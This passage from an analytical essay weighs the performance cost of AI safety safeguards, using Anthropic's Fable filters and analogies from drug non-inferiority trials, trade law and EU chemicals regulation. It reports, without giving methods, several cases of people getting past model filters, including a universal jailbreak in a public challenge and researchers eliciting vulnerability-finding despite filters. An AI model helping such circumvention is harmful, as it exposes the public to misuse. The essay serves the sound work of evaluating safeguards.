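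In one respect, the 93.18% understates how much performance the safeguards take away. Opus 4.8 does well on GPQA Diamond, so replacing Fable with Opus lowers the score there only a little. Anthropic says that Fable's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex, and professionals may need it for such tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards switched to Opus. The two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the safeguards may not explain the whole gap.

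Fable 5.1, released in September, shows the same pattern in a more ordinary field. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that an older model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench, named after site reliability engineering (keeping online services running). The score was 22.9% with this help and 10.7% when those tasks counted as failures, while the overall index fell by only one point.

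Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) comes closest to providing evidence of lost revenue. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Safeguards can also have drawbacks that test scores don't measure. Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days as a safeguard, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because it would have had to hand over its secret questions.

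### Unequal losses across languages

Users can also lose more or less depending on the language they write in. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models with altered copies of themselves. To make each copy, they used a version from which someone had removed the internal pattern that produces refusals. They then gave both versions 300 harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), in English and five other languages. Another AI model judged which answer was more helpful. The cost in language L is the probability that the judge prefers the copy without the safeguard:

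Cost(L) = P(unaligned answer preferred | L)

Averaged over the five languages other than English, Cost(L) − Cost(English) was 19.3 points for Google's Gemma 3, 10.9 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, 0.6 for Meta's Llama 3.3 and −10.3 for Alibaba's Qwen3.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that people who use languages other than English consistently lose more answer quality, but their figures support this for only two of the four models. They attribute the Qwen3 result to safety training that hardly works outside English, which leaves those users with better answers but less protection. Differences in answer length explain part of the gap for Gemma and Qwen2.5, but the gap was still substantial among answers of similar length, at 13.3 and 8.0 points.

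Counting only refusals would have missed many of the losses. On two of the three sets of requests, the aligned models refused hardly more often than the altered copies, but their answers in other languages contained fewer practical steps and covered less of the question.

### Estimating harms that rarely happen

A company can measure a loss of 1.5 points by running a test. It cannot measure a fall in bioweapons attacks that way, because it hopes to observe none with either version. Researchers therefore use stand-ins. The reason these are hard to interpret is clear from the quantities that make up the expected harm from misuse:

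Expected harm = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the model's help makes the attack succeed × harm per successful attack

The *attack success rate* is an estimate of the second quantity. Testers send the model many harmful requests, disguised in known ways, and count how often it complies. In Anthropic's test of 10,000 such prompts, the first-generation filters cut the rate from 86% to 4.4%. This is a large improvement, but a determined attacker will try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

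An *uplift trial* addresses the third quantity. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a group with the model or a group with only ordinary tools such as search engines. Both groups attempt a harmless task that resembles a step in a real attack, and the difference in their success rates is the uplift. These trials are slow and expensive, so they tend to be small. If each group has 50 people, and 40% succeed with the model and 20% without it, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about 2 to 38 percentage points. Comparing a safer version with the full version would require a third group, and the difference between the two versions would probably be even smaller than the uplift.

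A stand-in measure can improve while the real risk stays the same. In June 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 after Amazon researchers got it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). But the company also found that several weaker models, including ones from other developers, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, an attacker blocked by the new filter could have used another model, and the filter prevented very little harm of that kind.

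Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) describe a general version of this problem in *EvalSafetyGap*. When developers select or train models to score well, scores can rise while the quality they are meant to represent remains uncertain. Attack success rates are especially prone to this because developers train their filters on known attacks.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers make n attempts to break a safeguard and all of them fail. The true failure rate p may still be above zero. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

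(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model doesn't fail in *n* independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 3,000 attempts without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, and a model that received a million requests of that kind could fail a thousand times. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million attempts without a failure.

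One failure in n attempts raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n. Anthropic's testers found one high-risk flaw in 198,000 attempts on the newer filters, a rate the company reports as 0.005 per thousand. On the same assumptions, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 42,000, nearly five times the reported figure.

The assumptions fail when attackers learn. Someone whose first disguise doesn't work tries another, keeps whatever partly worked and tells other people about it, so the chance of success rises over time. Once somebody finds a method that works on every request, the next attempt with it will almost certainly succeed, no matter how many earlier attempts failed.

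Anthropic's experience in early 2025 shows how quickly a clean record can end. In about 3,000 hours of attempts on the prototype filters, 183 participants found no universal jailbreak. The company then invited the public to attack an improved version for a week. Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants made more than 300,000 chat attempts in total, so on the fifth day the rule of three would have given a reassuringly low upper bound on the success rate.

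The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not repair the filters during the week. A successful jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse. Some jailbreaks that Anthropic later studied lowered a model's GPQA Diamond score from 74% to as low as 32%. A filter may therefore still prevent some harm after attackers get past it, but a count of clean attempts doesn't measure how much.

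### How imprecise gains affect the decision

In the worked example, the company could run both versions on 10,000 test tasks within days and learn that the safer one loses 1.5 points, give or take about 1.1. Using the same tasks for both would narrow the range. A sales trial would give a first estimate of the $30m within weeks.

Measuring the difference in incidents would take far longer. Even if the company sold both versions side by side, and the true rates were four incidents a year for the full version and one for the safer version, the safer version would have at least as many incidents as the full version in about one year out of eight. The rule of three also applies to time, so the company would need nine months without an incident to show that the rate is below four a year. A version that averages one incident a year has only a 47% chance of going that long without one. By then, the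 company might have replaced the version it was measuring, as Anthropic did when it replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 12 weeks.

This difference tilts decisions towards the full version if managers count only demonstrated effects. They weigh a $30m loss against an unproven gain, which they treat as zero. That is a mistake, because three incidents avoided is still the best estimate even when the range around it is wide. OpenAI followed this pattern when it released HH without testing it for sycophancy.

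Imprecise measurement can favor the safer version when the possible harm is extreme. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable's biology filter without being able to say how many attacks it would prevent. Losses are not always well measured either. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Losses to small groups, such as virologists or Thai speakers, are also easy to miss in an average.

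Outsiders may get the opposite impression from the one managers get, because companies tend to publish safety gains and keep commercial losses private. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it reported blocking the attack over 99% of the time, but said only that the new filter would flag harmless coding requests "more often".

### Does safety have to cost anything?

Some developers and researchers would argue that a well-made safety measure involves no trade-off, or even improves the product, because customers want a model that behaves well. There is decent evidence for a modest version of this view. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities from their data filtering. The newer classifiers are more robust than the old ones, refuse fewer requests and use less computing, so the old system's drawbacks were partly due to immature engineering.

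In a check by Yoon and colleagues covering three models and three languages other than English, the judge preferred the aligned model's answer to that of a copy with its refusals removed about 59% of the time. Safety training may therefore have made the answers more helpful overall, while helping some languages less than others. But removing a model's refusals can damage it in other ways, which may be why the altered copies did worse.

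The evidence against the strong version is better. Ordinary safety training lowered the Llama model's score on following instructions by 24 points. The 2025 survey concludes that methods for reducing the tax still leave a slight loss. Tice and colleagues reported a small loss, but even that was up to four points on average. Some findings of no loss may also come from tests that are too easy. Ulurmak and Kurban report that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks no longer separate the best models well, and a model could lose a good deal of ability while its score on such a test barely changed.

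The drawbacks of safeguards also depend on how much protection a model needs. The newer classifiers had almost no drawbacks when they covered a narrow set of weapons topics. Months later, the much broader filters on Fable 5, a more dangerous model, interrupted up to one session in twenty. Better engineering had reduced the drawbacks of a given level of protection, but Fable 5 needed much more protection.

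A developer who claims that a safety measure has no downside should say which users and tasks the claim covers. If the claim holds for all of them, the developer has no commercial reason to keep selling the version without the measure.

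## How medicine sets a margin for acceptable loss

Drug regulators often have to judge a new treatment that may work slightly less well than the existing one but has fewer side effects. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), an international guideline adopted by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), accepts that such a treatment can be useful. The hard part is showing that the new treatment isn't much less effective. Medicine usually does this with a *non-inferiority trial*, an adequacy test that uses a strict statistical rule to determine whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance.

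### How a non-inferiority trial works

In an ordinary drug trial, researchers start from the assumption that the new drug has no advantage and try to disprove it. Finding no clear difference between two drugs doesn't show that they are equally good, because the trial may have been too small to tell them apart.

Researchers in a non-inferiority trial start from the opposite assumption, that the new treatment is unacceptably worse. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) writes C for the effect of the existing treatment (the control), T for the effect of the new one, and M for the margin:

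Null hypothesis: C − T ≥ M

Alternative: C − T < M

The researchers choose M, assign patients to the two treatments at random, and measure the difference in results. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The new treatment passes only if the largest loss in that interval is smaller than M.

A small trial gives a wide confidence interval, so the new treatment will probably fail the test even if it is just as good as the existing one. This suits a system in which the drug maker has to prove that its product works.

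The term "non-inferior" is a little misleading, since a drug can be measurably worse and still qualify. If the confidence interval for the loss runs from 0.5 to 1.5 points and the margin is 2, the new drug is almost certainly worse than the old one, but it passes because the whole interval is below the margin.

### M1 and M2

The FDA distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole effect of the existing treatment compared with a placebo (a dummy treatment). If the new drug could be worse than the existing one by that much, it might do nothing. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that clinicians would accept, and it cannot exceed M1.

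Reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, shows how M1 and M2 are used together. In earlier trials, the existing drug, streptokinase, had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, and the lower end of the 95% interval was 2.1 points. The FDA used that more cautious figure as M1. Clinicians decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out a 1.05-point increase in the death rate over streptokinase, and the FDA approved the drug.

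M1 came from old trials because it would have been unethical to give heart attack patients a placebo when an effective drug existed. Relying on old trials is a weakness of the method. If streptokinase had worked less well in the new trial than in the old ones, perhaps because other care had improved, a useless drug could have passed. Death rates among untreated patients were falling, so for later drugs of this type the FDA set the margin as a ratio of death rates instead of a difference.

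The same choice matters for AI models. If a model's success rate drops three points from 80%, its failure rate rises from 20% to 23%, which many users wouldn't notice. The same drop from 99% raises the failure rate from 1% to 4%, and someone who relied on the model to run unattended would have four times as many mistakes to fix.

M2 is a matter of judgement. According to the FDA, it can be wider when failure is reversible, or when the new drug has fewer serious side effects or another important advantage. For antibiotics, a margin of 10 to 15 percentage points is common. For drugs that prevent heart attacks and strokes, M2 is customarily half of M1. Europe's medicines regulator, the EMA, offers no general rule and requires a justification for each case.

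The European federation of drug companies' statisticians, EFSPI, objected to this in comments on the FDA's 2010 draft, calling the choice of M2 "subjective and probably in many cases not well-understood". It proposed that beating M1 should be enough, since the trial's purpose is to show that the drug works. The FDA kept M2 without redefining it, as Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports.

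The statisticians are right that M2 is subjective, but dropping it would let a drug with any effect at all replace a much better one. For an AI company, the equivalent would be accepting any safer version that was more useful than no model at all.

A better criticism is that M2 partly reflects the cost of trials. The FDA acknowledges that heart drugs rarely have to keep more than half of the old drug's benefit because a stricter margin would require impractically large trials. AI developers have less of an excuse for a loose margin, since running a thousand more test tasks costs far less than recruiting a thousand more patients.

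### The worked example with a three-point margin

Suppose the company in the worked example decides, before testing, that it will accept a loss of up to three points. The full version then solves 80.0% of the tasks and the safer version 78.5%. If each version attempts its own random set of n tasks, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[(0.800 × 0.200 + 0.785 × 0.215) / n]

and the 95% interval is the measured difference plus or minus 1.96 × SE. With 2,000 tasks per version, the SE is 1.28 points. The results for this and two other designs are below, with the difference given as the safer version's score minus the full version's.

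| Design | Measured difference | 95% interval | Result with a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 separate tasks per version | −1.5 | −4.0 to +1.0 | Fails |
| 8,000 separate tasks per version | −1.5 | −2.8 to −0.2 | Passes |
| The same 2,000 tasks for both | −1.5 | −2.8 to −0.2 | Passes |

With 2,000 separate tasks, the company can't rule out a loss of four points, so the safer version fails. An ordinary test on the same data would find no significant difference, and a careless manager could report that the two versions were equally good. With 8,000 tasks, the whole interval is below zero, so the safer version is demonstrably worse, but it passes because the interval stays within the acceptable margin.

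The company had already decided that it could accept a loss of less than three points, but it lacked good evidence that the loss was that small.

The third design is much cheaper. Suppose both versions attempt the same 2,000 tasks. Both solve 1,500 of them, only the full version solves another 100, only the safer version solves another 70, and neither solves the remaining 330. The scores are still 80.0% and 78.5%. Writing b for the share that only the full version solves (5.0%) and c for the share that only the safer version solves (3.5%), the standard error is

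SE = √[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

which comes to 0.65 points, about half of the earlier figure. With separate sets, one version may happen to get easier tasks. Shared tasks remove that source of luck, so the uncertainty comes only from the 170 tasks on which the versions differ. The advantage is smaller if the models' answers vary a lot from one run to the next, because more tasks will then come out differently by chance.

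Even if the true loss is 1.5 points, the company may measure a different number, and a test with 8,000 separate tasks per version would pass the safer version only about 65% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 11,500 tasks per version. If the margin is two points instead of three, reaching 80% takes about 103,000 tasks per version, because the true loss is only half a point below the margin.

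So a developer that wants to keep selling the full version could set a very tight margin, run a small test and announce that the safer version had failed. A developer could also make the safer version pass by widening the margin after seeing the data, for example to 4.5 points for the first result in the table. The FDA doesn't accept a finding of non-inferiority if the researchers chose the margin after they knew the results.

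The comparison can also be stricter than the job requires. With 2,000 tasks, the safer version fails the comparison, but the interval for its own score runs from 76.7% to 80.3%, entirely above the 75% that the customers' contracts require. If the contracts describe the customers' needs well, the company should probably use the 75% requirement as its main test. The three-point margin is more useful when nobody has written down how good the model has to be, as is usual with a general-purpose chatbot.

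### Poor trials can hide a loss

In a trial meant to show that a drug is better than a placebo, sloppy work usually hurts the company that paid for it, because the drug's effect is harder to see when patients forget their pills or doctors misdiagnose people. In a non-inferiority trial, the same mistakes can help the company by making a worse drug look similar to a better one. The FDA notes that researchers then have a "much weaker stimulus" to prevent these mistakes.

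AI tests have the same problem. If an automatic grader misgrades a fifth of the answers at random, a true loss of four points will appear as about 2.4 points, which is inside the three-point margin. Overly easy benchmarks, like those that Ulurmak and Kurban counted, also make losses look smaller.

Statisticians call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its *assay sensitivity*. The best way to demonstrate it is to add a third group that receives a placebo, but giving patients a placebo is often unethical. AI developers can easily do the equivalent by running an older, clearly weaker model on the same tasks. If the test doesn't show that the older model performs worse than the full version, they shouldn't trust it to compare the full version with the safer one.

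### Sotorasib: a lower dose with fewer side effects

Choosing between two doses of a drug is probably medicine's closest parallel to choosing between two versions of a model. The company and the active ingredient are the same, and the higher dose may bring more benefit, more harm and more revenue.

Cancer researchers have traditionally raised the dose until about a quarter of patients became seriously ill, then used the highest dose patients could tolerate. This made some sense for chemotherapy, which kills more cancer cells at higher doses, but newer drugs that act on a single protein may reach their full effect at much lower doses. The FDA now considers the old approach outdated, according to *FDA finalizes guidance on dose optimization studies for cancer drugs* (Eglovitch, 2024). In 2021 it started *Project Optimus* to get companies to compare doses early and choose one for its safety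 and tolerability as well as its effect on the cancer.

Amgen's drug sotorasib treats lung cancers with a particular mutation. In early trials, tumours shrank at doses as low as a fifth of the one Amgen chose, and higher doses hardly raised the amount of the drug in the blood, according to KFF Health News' *Amgen Plows Ahead With Costly, Highly Toxic Cancer Dosing Despite FDA Challenge*. The FDA nevertheless gave the drug conditional approval in 2021 at 960 mg a day, and required Amgen to compare that dose with 240 mg.

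Hochmair, Vermaelen and colleagues (2023), in *Sotorasib 960 mg versus 240 mg in pretreated KRAS G12C advanced NSCLC*, reported the results for 209 patients.

| | 960 mg | 240 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose tumours responded | 32.7% | 24.8% |
| Median time until the cancer progressed or the patient died | 5.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Median survival | 13.0 months | 11.7 months |
| Patients with severe side effects from the drug | 35.6% | 19.2% |
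| Patients who stopped treatment because of side effects | 12.5% | 9.6% |

The safety gain is fairly clear. From these rates, the 95% interval for the reduction in severe side effects runs from about 4 to 28 percentage points. The loss of benefit is much less certain, since tumour response at the lower dose could be anywhere from about 20 points worse to 4 points better. AI developers usually have the opposite problem, because they measure the loss well but the gain poorly.

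Hochmair and colleagues, whose study Amgen funded, concluded that 960 mg had the better balance of benefit and risk. Mark Ratain, an oncologist at the University of Chicago who has testified for makers of generic drugs, disagrees. In *Reducing Drug Toxicity and Costs Through Off-Label Dosing* (2025), he argues that the approved dose appears excessive and suggests that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, could pay for only 240 mg a day.

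The trial can't settle this because it had no non-inferiority margin and, as Hochmair and colleagues acknowledged in their 2024 journal article, was too small for formal hypothesis tests. The lower dose would have failed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10 points for tumour response, and the higher dose would have failed a test of whether it was better. Ruling out a 10-point loss would have taken about 320 patients per group, three times as many as the trial had, even if the doses were equally effective.

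In December, Amgen (2023) announced that the FDA considered the required comparison complete and that the dose would remain at the higher level, 960 mg. FDA officials later pointed to the longer survival at that dose, according to Ratain, although the difference was not statistically significant.

That argument deserves some weight. The best estimate was a 25% lower rate of death at 960 mg, with an interval from 47% lower to 7% higher, and many people with a fatal cancer would put up with diarrhoea for a fair chance of another month. But the argument is a reason to run a larger trial. The dose already on the label stayed in place by default because the evidence was so weak.

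Amgen also had a financial reason to prefer the higher dose. The drug cost more than $20,000 a month at that dose, and KFF Health News calculated that keeping it protected 75% of the revenue. The FDA has little power to change a drug's dose once it is on the market, so Project Optimus pushes companies to compare doses before approval. A former FDA reviewer told KFF Health News that this adds six months to a year and millions of dollars to development. A popular AI model is also hard to withdraw, as OpenAI found when it removed GPT-4o and restored it within days.

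The same reduction in dose had a very different effect in another disease. In a colorectal cancer trial that combined sotorasib with a second drug, tumours responded in 26.4% of patients on 960 mg and only 5.7% of those on 240 mg (Healio, 2023). The FDA approved the combination with the higher dose. A doctor who assumed the lung cancer result applied to sotorasib in general would have chosen badly for these patients. A developer can make the same mistake by relying on a model's average score across all uses.

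### Protected metrics in software experiments

Software companies use a version of this method when they test changes on their users. A team picks one measure it hopes to improve and several it wants to protect, called *guardrail metrics*, such as loading speed, crashes or visits. With a non-inferiority test, the team may launch the change only if the interval for each guardrail metric rules out a loss larger than that metric's margin.

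Many teams use a weaker rule and launch if no guardrail shows a statistically significant drop. This gives teams an incentive to run small experiments, which are less likely to detect a drop. Suppose a company will accept a 0.5% fall in visits. One experiment gives an interval from −0.4% to +0.1%, and a smaller one gives −0.9% to +0.3%. Both changes pass the weaker rule because neither shows a significant drop, but the second fails the non-inferiority rule because visits could have fallen by 0.9%.

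For a safer product, the usual roles can be swapped, so the team tries to improve safety and sets a margin for how much usefulness it can lose. Facebook's engineers did roughly this with their news feed, but their margin was zero. With a margin of, say, half a percent, they might have kept the stronger version of the ranking.

Many guardrails make a launch harder. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. A company that keeps adding guardrails for usefulness will therefore reject nearly every safer version, unless it also runs larger experiments. Protecting a few measures that matter and testing them properly is better.

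People who leave an experiment can also distort its results. In a separate trial that compared sotorasib with chemotherapy, 23 of the 174 patients assigned to chemotherapy never took it, compared with 2 of the 171 assigned to sotorasib. FDA reviewers Puthiamadathil, Song and Vellanki (2023), in *Sotorasib for KRAS G12C Mutated … Lung Cancer*, saw this as a sign of possible bias, because the patients who remained in the two groups were no longer comparable. Biologists who give up on a heavily filtered model would distort a software experiment in the same way.

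Counting everyone assigned to each version avoids that error, but it can hide a serious loss for the few users the filter affects. The company needs one figure for all users and another for those whose requests the change affected.

### Small losses that add up

A margin limits the loss in one comparison, but developers replace their models several times a year. Suppose each new safer version scores 1.5 percentage points lower than the one before, so the share of tasks solved falls from 80.0% to 78.5%, 77.0%, 75.5% and 74.0%. With enough test tasks, every version passes a three-point margin, but the fourth one breaches the customers' contracts.

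In medicine, this drift is known as *biocreep*. cttir's *Non-Inferiority Margin Selection*, a statistics tutorial, describes it as the result of approving one non-inferior treatment after another without returning to a comparison with a placebo. It is harder to say how often this has happened with real drugs. The FDA's use of M1 guards against the worst case, as long as researchers calculate M1 from placebo-controlled trials and not from the previous non-inferiority trial.

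One remedy for AI is to keep the original full version as a fixed reference and limit the total loss measured against it. This works for abilities that users already rely on, such as following instructions in a particular format. It works less well for general ability, because new models tend to be much better than old ones. A heavily restricted model in 2026 can easily beat an unrestricted one from 2024 and still be far worse than the model its developer could have released. Developers therefore also need to compare each safer version with the current full version.

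The EMA has drafted a newer guideline that also covers trials meant to show that a treatment is not much riskier than an existing one. Risk can drift in such comparisons too. A developer that checks only whether each AI model is about as safe as the last could approve a long series of models, each slightly less safe than the one before.

### What AI developers would have to fix in advance

The margin is only one of several choices that can change the result. The two GPQA Diamond scores for Fable 5, 93% and 56%, came from the same model with fallback on and off. A developer that could choose between them afterwards could pass or fail almost any margin. Before testing, it should therefore write down:

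- which two versions it will compare, with the same settings and computing budget that customers will get
- the tasks, how it will grade them, and whether a refusal counts as a failure
- the margin, the reason for it, and whether it is a difference in scores or a ratio of failure rates
- the number of tasks, and the weaker model that will show whether the test can detect a real loss
- the fixed reference for limiting the total loss over several generations

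It should also record who chose the margin. In medicine, the company usually proposes one and the regulator can reject it. An AI developer that sets its own margin, runs its own test and earns more if the test comes out one way has a conflict of interest, even if everyone involved is honest. Publishing the margin before the test would help, because outsiders could object while there was still time to change it.

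A single margin for all uses isn't enough. Suppose 5% of the test tasks are about drug doses, and the safer version loses 20 points on those and half a point on everything else. The average loss is

0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 1.5 points

which is the loss in the worked example. The safer version would pass with 8,000 tasks, and a nurse who used it to check doses would be in trouble.

The FDA's reasons for a wider or narrower M2 apply fairly well to AI models. A five-point loss may be fine for drafting emails, where the user reads the result and can fix it. For code, the right margin depends on whether anyone tests the program before it is used. For drug doses or emergency calls, where a mistake may be irreversible, even a one-point loss could be too much. The developer should choose these uses before testing, because searching through a hundred categories afterwards will turn up a few large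 losses by chance.

Strict margins for narrow uses require many test tasks. If both versions have a true success rate of 80% on drug-dose tasks, the developer needs about 6,300 separate tasks per version to have an 80% chance of ruling out a two-point loss. Testing both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number considerably, but someone with medical training would still have to write the tasks and check the answers.

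The non-inferiority test also doesn't measure how much safer the safer version is. A version that prevents three incidents a year must meet the same three-point margin as a version that prevents one every ten years. The FDA allows a wider margin for a drug with an important safety advantage. An AI developer could do the same with a rule written in advance, for example three points normally and five if the safer version at least halves the expected harm. The developer would then need a credible estimate of that harm.

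## Legal tests of whether a less harmful option would do

A necessity test usually puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the more harmful option, whereas in a non-inferiority trial the maker of the new treatment has to show that it is good enough. Courts and regulators have applied necessity tests for decades to restrictions of rights, import bans and toxic chemicals. American courts ask a related question about product designs in injury suits and about lending models in discrimination cases. The less harmful option usually works slightly less well, so all of these tests need a way to deal with that loss.

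### Proportionality review

Courts in Germany, Canada, the European Union and many other places use *proportionality review* to decide whether a government may restrict a right or freedom. The court first checks that the measure has a legitimate aim and helps to achieve it. The next stage is necessity, which the measure fails if a less restrictive one would achieve the aim equally well. If the measure passes, the court finally weighs its benefits against its harms.

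The *Cassis de Dijon* case of 1979 is a simple example. Germany did not allow fruit liqueurs with less than 25% alcohol, which kept out a weaker French blackcurrant liqueur. The government argued, among other things, that the rule stopped producers from misleading buyers. The European Court of Justice replied that a label stating the alcohol content would do that.

A label informs buyers at least as well as a ban does, so that case was easy. Requiring "equally well" becomes a problem when the alternative works slightly less well, because any loss would let the harmful measure stand. Canada's Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009). Alberta had begun to require a photograph on every driving licence to prevent identity fraud. A Hutterite community with a religious objection to photographs asked for licences without them, marked as not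 valid for identification. The majority said that an alternative need not achieve the aim to exactly the same degree, since a government could otherwise define its aim so precisely that no alternative would qualify. The court still upheld the photograph rule by four votes to three, because the majority thought the exemption would weaken the protection against fraud too much.

For an AI model, the full version corresponds to the government's measure, the risk it poses to outsiders corresponds to the restriction, and the safer version corresponds to the less harmful alternative.

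### The trade-law version

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) limits the barriers countries can put up against each other's goods. Article XX allows exceptions for measures "necessary" for certain aims, such as protecting health, and Article XIV of the parallel agreement on services works similarly. Here it is the safety measure that needs justifying, and the harm is to trade. The nearest AI equivalent is therefore a broad safeguard, such as the block on biology questions in Fable 5, with a narrower filter as the less restrictive alternative.

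The WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes until 2019, described the order of argument in *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007):

1. The defending country shows that its measure is necessary, given the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how much trade it restricts.
2. The complaining country names a less restrictive alternative.
3. The defending country can reply that the alternative would not reach its chosen level of protection. It can also reply that the alternative is not reasonably available, because it is merely theoretical or involves "prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties".
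4. If either reply succeeds, the measure counts as necessary.

The second step decided much of *US – Gambling* (2005), in which Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against online betting from abroad. The first tribunal, called a panel, ruled against the United States for refusing to discuss alternatives with Antigua. The Appellate Body reversed this and, as the campaign network Our World Is Not for Sale pointed out, faulted Antigua for not proposing a reasonably available alternative. A country does not have to identify and rule out every possible alternative to its own law.

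That is sensible when both sides know roughly what the options are. It would work badly for AI models, because outsiders rarely know which safer versions a developer has built or could build. A biologist who thinks Fable's filter is too broad can't train a narrower one and measure how many attackers it would let through.

The outcome of the third step depends heavily on who decides what the chosen level of protection is. *Korea – Beef* (2000) concerned a rule that made butchers choose between selling domestic and imported beef. Korea wanted to stop them from passing off cheap imported beef as more expensive domestic beef. Most small shops kept selling domestic beef, and by 1998 about 45,000 shops sold it, while about 5,000 sold imports. The panel thought that inspections, record-keeping and fines would be enough, since Korea relied on these against the same fraud in pork, seafood and restaurant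 beef.

Korea replied that it had chosen to eliminate fraud, and that those methods would only reduce it. The WTO Appellate Body thought it unlikely that Korea had aimed to eliminate fraud, because that would probably have required a complete ban on imports. It assumed that Korea wanted to reduce fraud considerably, which ordinary policing could do.

Policing would have cost the Korean government more than the rule did, but this did not help its case, because the rule had saved public money by shifting the cost of enforcement onto imported beef and the shops that sold it. A developer's argument that a safer version is too expensive would probably fail for a similar reason if the full version is cheaper only because outsiders bear most of the harm.

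In *EC – Asbestos* (2001), the WTO Appellate Body upheld France's ban on chrysotile asbestos. Canada, an exporter, had argued that people could use it safely with precautions. France's chosen level of protection was a "halt" to the spread of asbestos-related risks, and the Appellate Body accepted this without requiring France to quantify the risk. France could allow substitute fibres even though they might carry some risk, because that risk was smaller. Controlled use of asbestos did not count as an alternative because it would have let part of the original risk continue.

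Brazil, too, persuaded the Appellate Body that its measure was necessary. It had banned imports of retreaded tyres (worn tyres with a new tread), which become waste sooner than new ones. Piles of waste tyres can catch fire, and mosquitoes that spread dengue breed in them. The European Communities suggested better collection, landfill, incineration and recycling instead. But Brazil had chosen to reduce the risk "to the maximum extent possible", and disposing of waste tyres could not do this as well as keeping retreaded tyres out. Landfill and incineration also had risks of their own, and recycling was too costly to deal with enough tyres.

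Brazil lost on another point. It had exempted its partners in the South American trade bloc MERCOSUR from the ban, and its courts had let in used tyres. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, the Appellate Body found that these exceptions meant Brazil applied the ban in a way that discriminated arbitrarily or unjustifiably.

The Appellate Body calls its method "weighing and balancing". The legal scholar Regan (2007) argues that it doesn't really balance anything, and that it had based every decision on the level of protection the country chose. The slightly later tyres ruling fits that account well. *Korea – Beef* fits it too, but there the Appellate Body inferred Korea's level from the measure Korea had adopted instead of accepting the level the government stated.

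Letting a country choose its own level of protection makes sense because its government answers to the people whose health is at stake. The same argument does not support letting a developer choose its own level of capability and then call the full version necessary to reach it, because most of the people who bear the added risk have no say in the developer's choice.

### The lead chromate pigments

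European chemicals law is a closer parallel to the choice between two model versions, because it requires the company selling a hazardous product to justify doing so. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, companies need authorisation to sell or use any substance on a list of especially dangerous ones. If scientists cannot determine a safe level of exposure, the applicant must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that there is no suitable alternative.

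Two pigments, lead sulfochromate yellow and lead chromate molybdate sulfate red, were added to the list in 2012 because they can cause cancer and harm reproduction. Manufacturers used them on cranes, steel bridges, warning signs and roads because they were bright and durable. In November 2013, DCC Maastricht applied to keep selling both pigments for six uses.

An expert committee of the European Chemicals Agency agreed with the company that there was no suitable alternative. But paint makers and their customers reported in a public consultation that they already used substitutes. Two member states and Norway said they did not use the pigments in yellow road markings, and one of those member states had banned that use 20 years earlier.

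The European Commission authorised all six uses anyway. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.9.2016* (2016) acknowledged "difficulties in fully ascertaining" that there were no feasible alternatives, and set conditions to address that doubt. Customers could use the pigments only if they needed a certain performance in colour, opacity, durability or a few other respects, and no other substance could provide it. Customers had until June 2017 to explain why they needed the pigments. The Commission also capped sales at 3,000 tonnes a year and set earlier review dates than the committee had recommended.

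Sweden, which had voted against the authorisation, sued. In March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled it in *Sweden v Commission*, and the Commission appealed.

#### What the courts held about doubt

The General Court ruled that if it is still uncertain whether alternatives exist, the applicant "has not discharged the burden of proof" and cannot receive an authorisation (quoted in the European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives*, 2020). On appeal, the Commission objected that nobody could meet this standard, since new information can overturn any scientific assessment.

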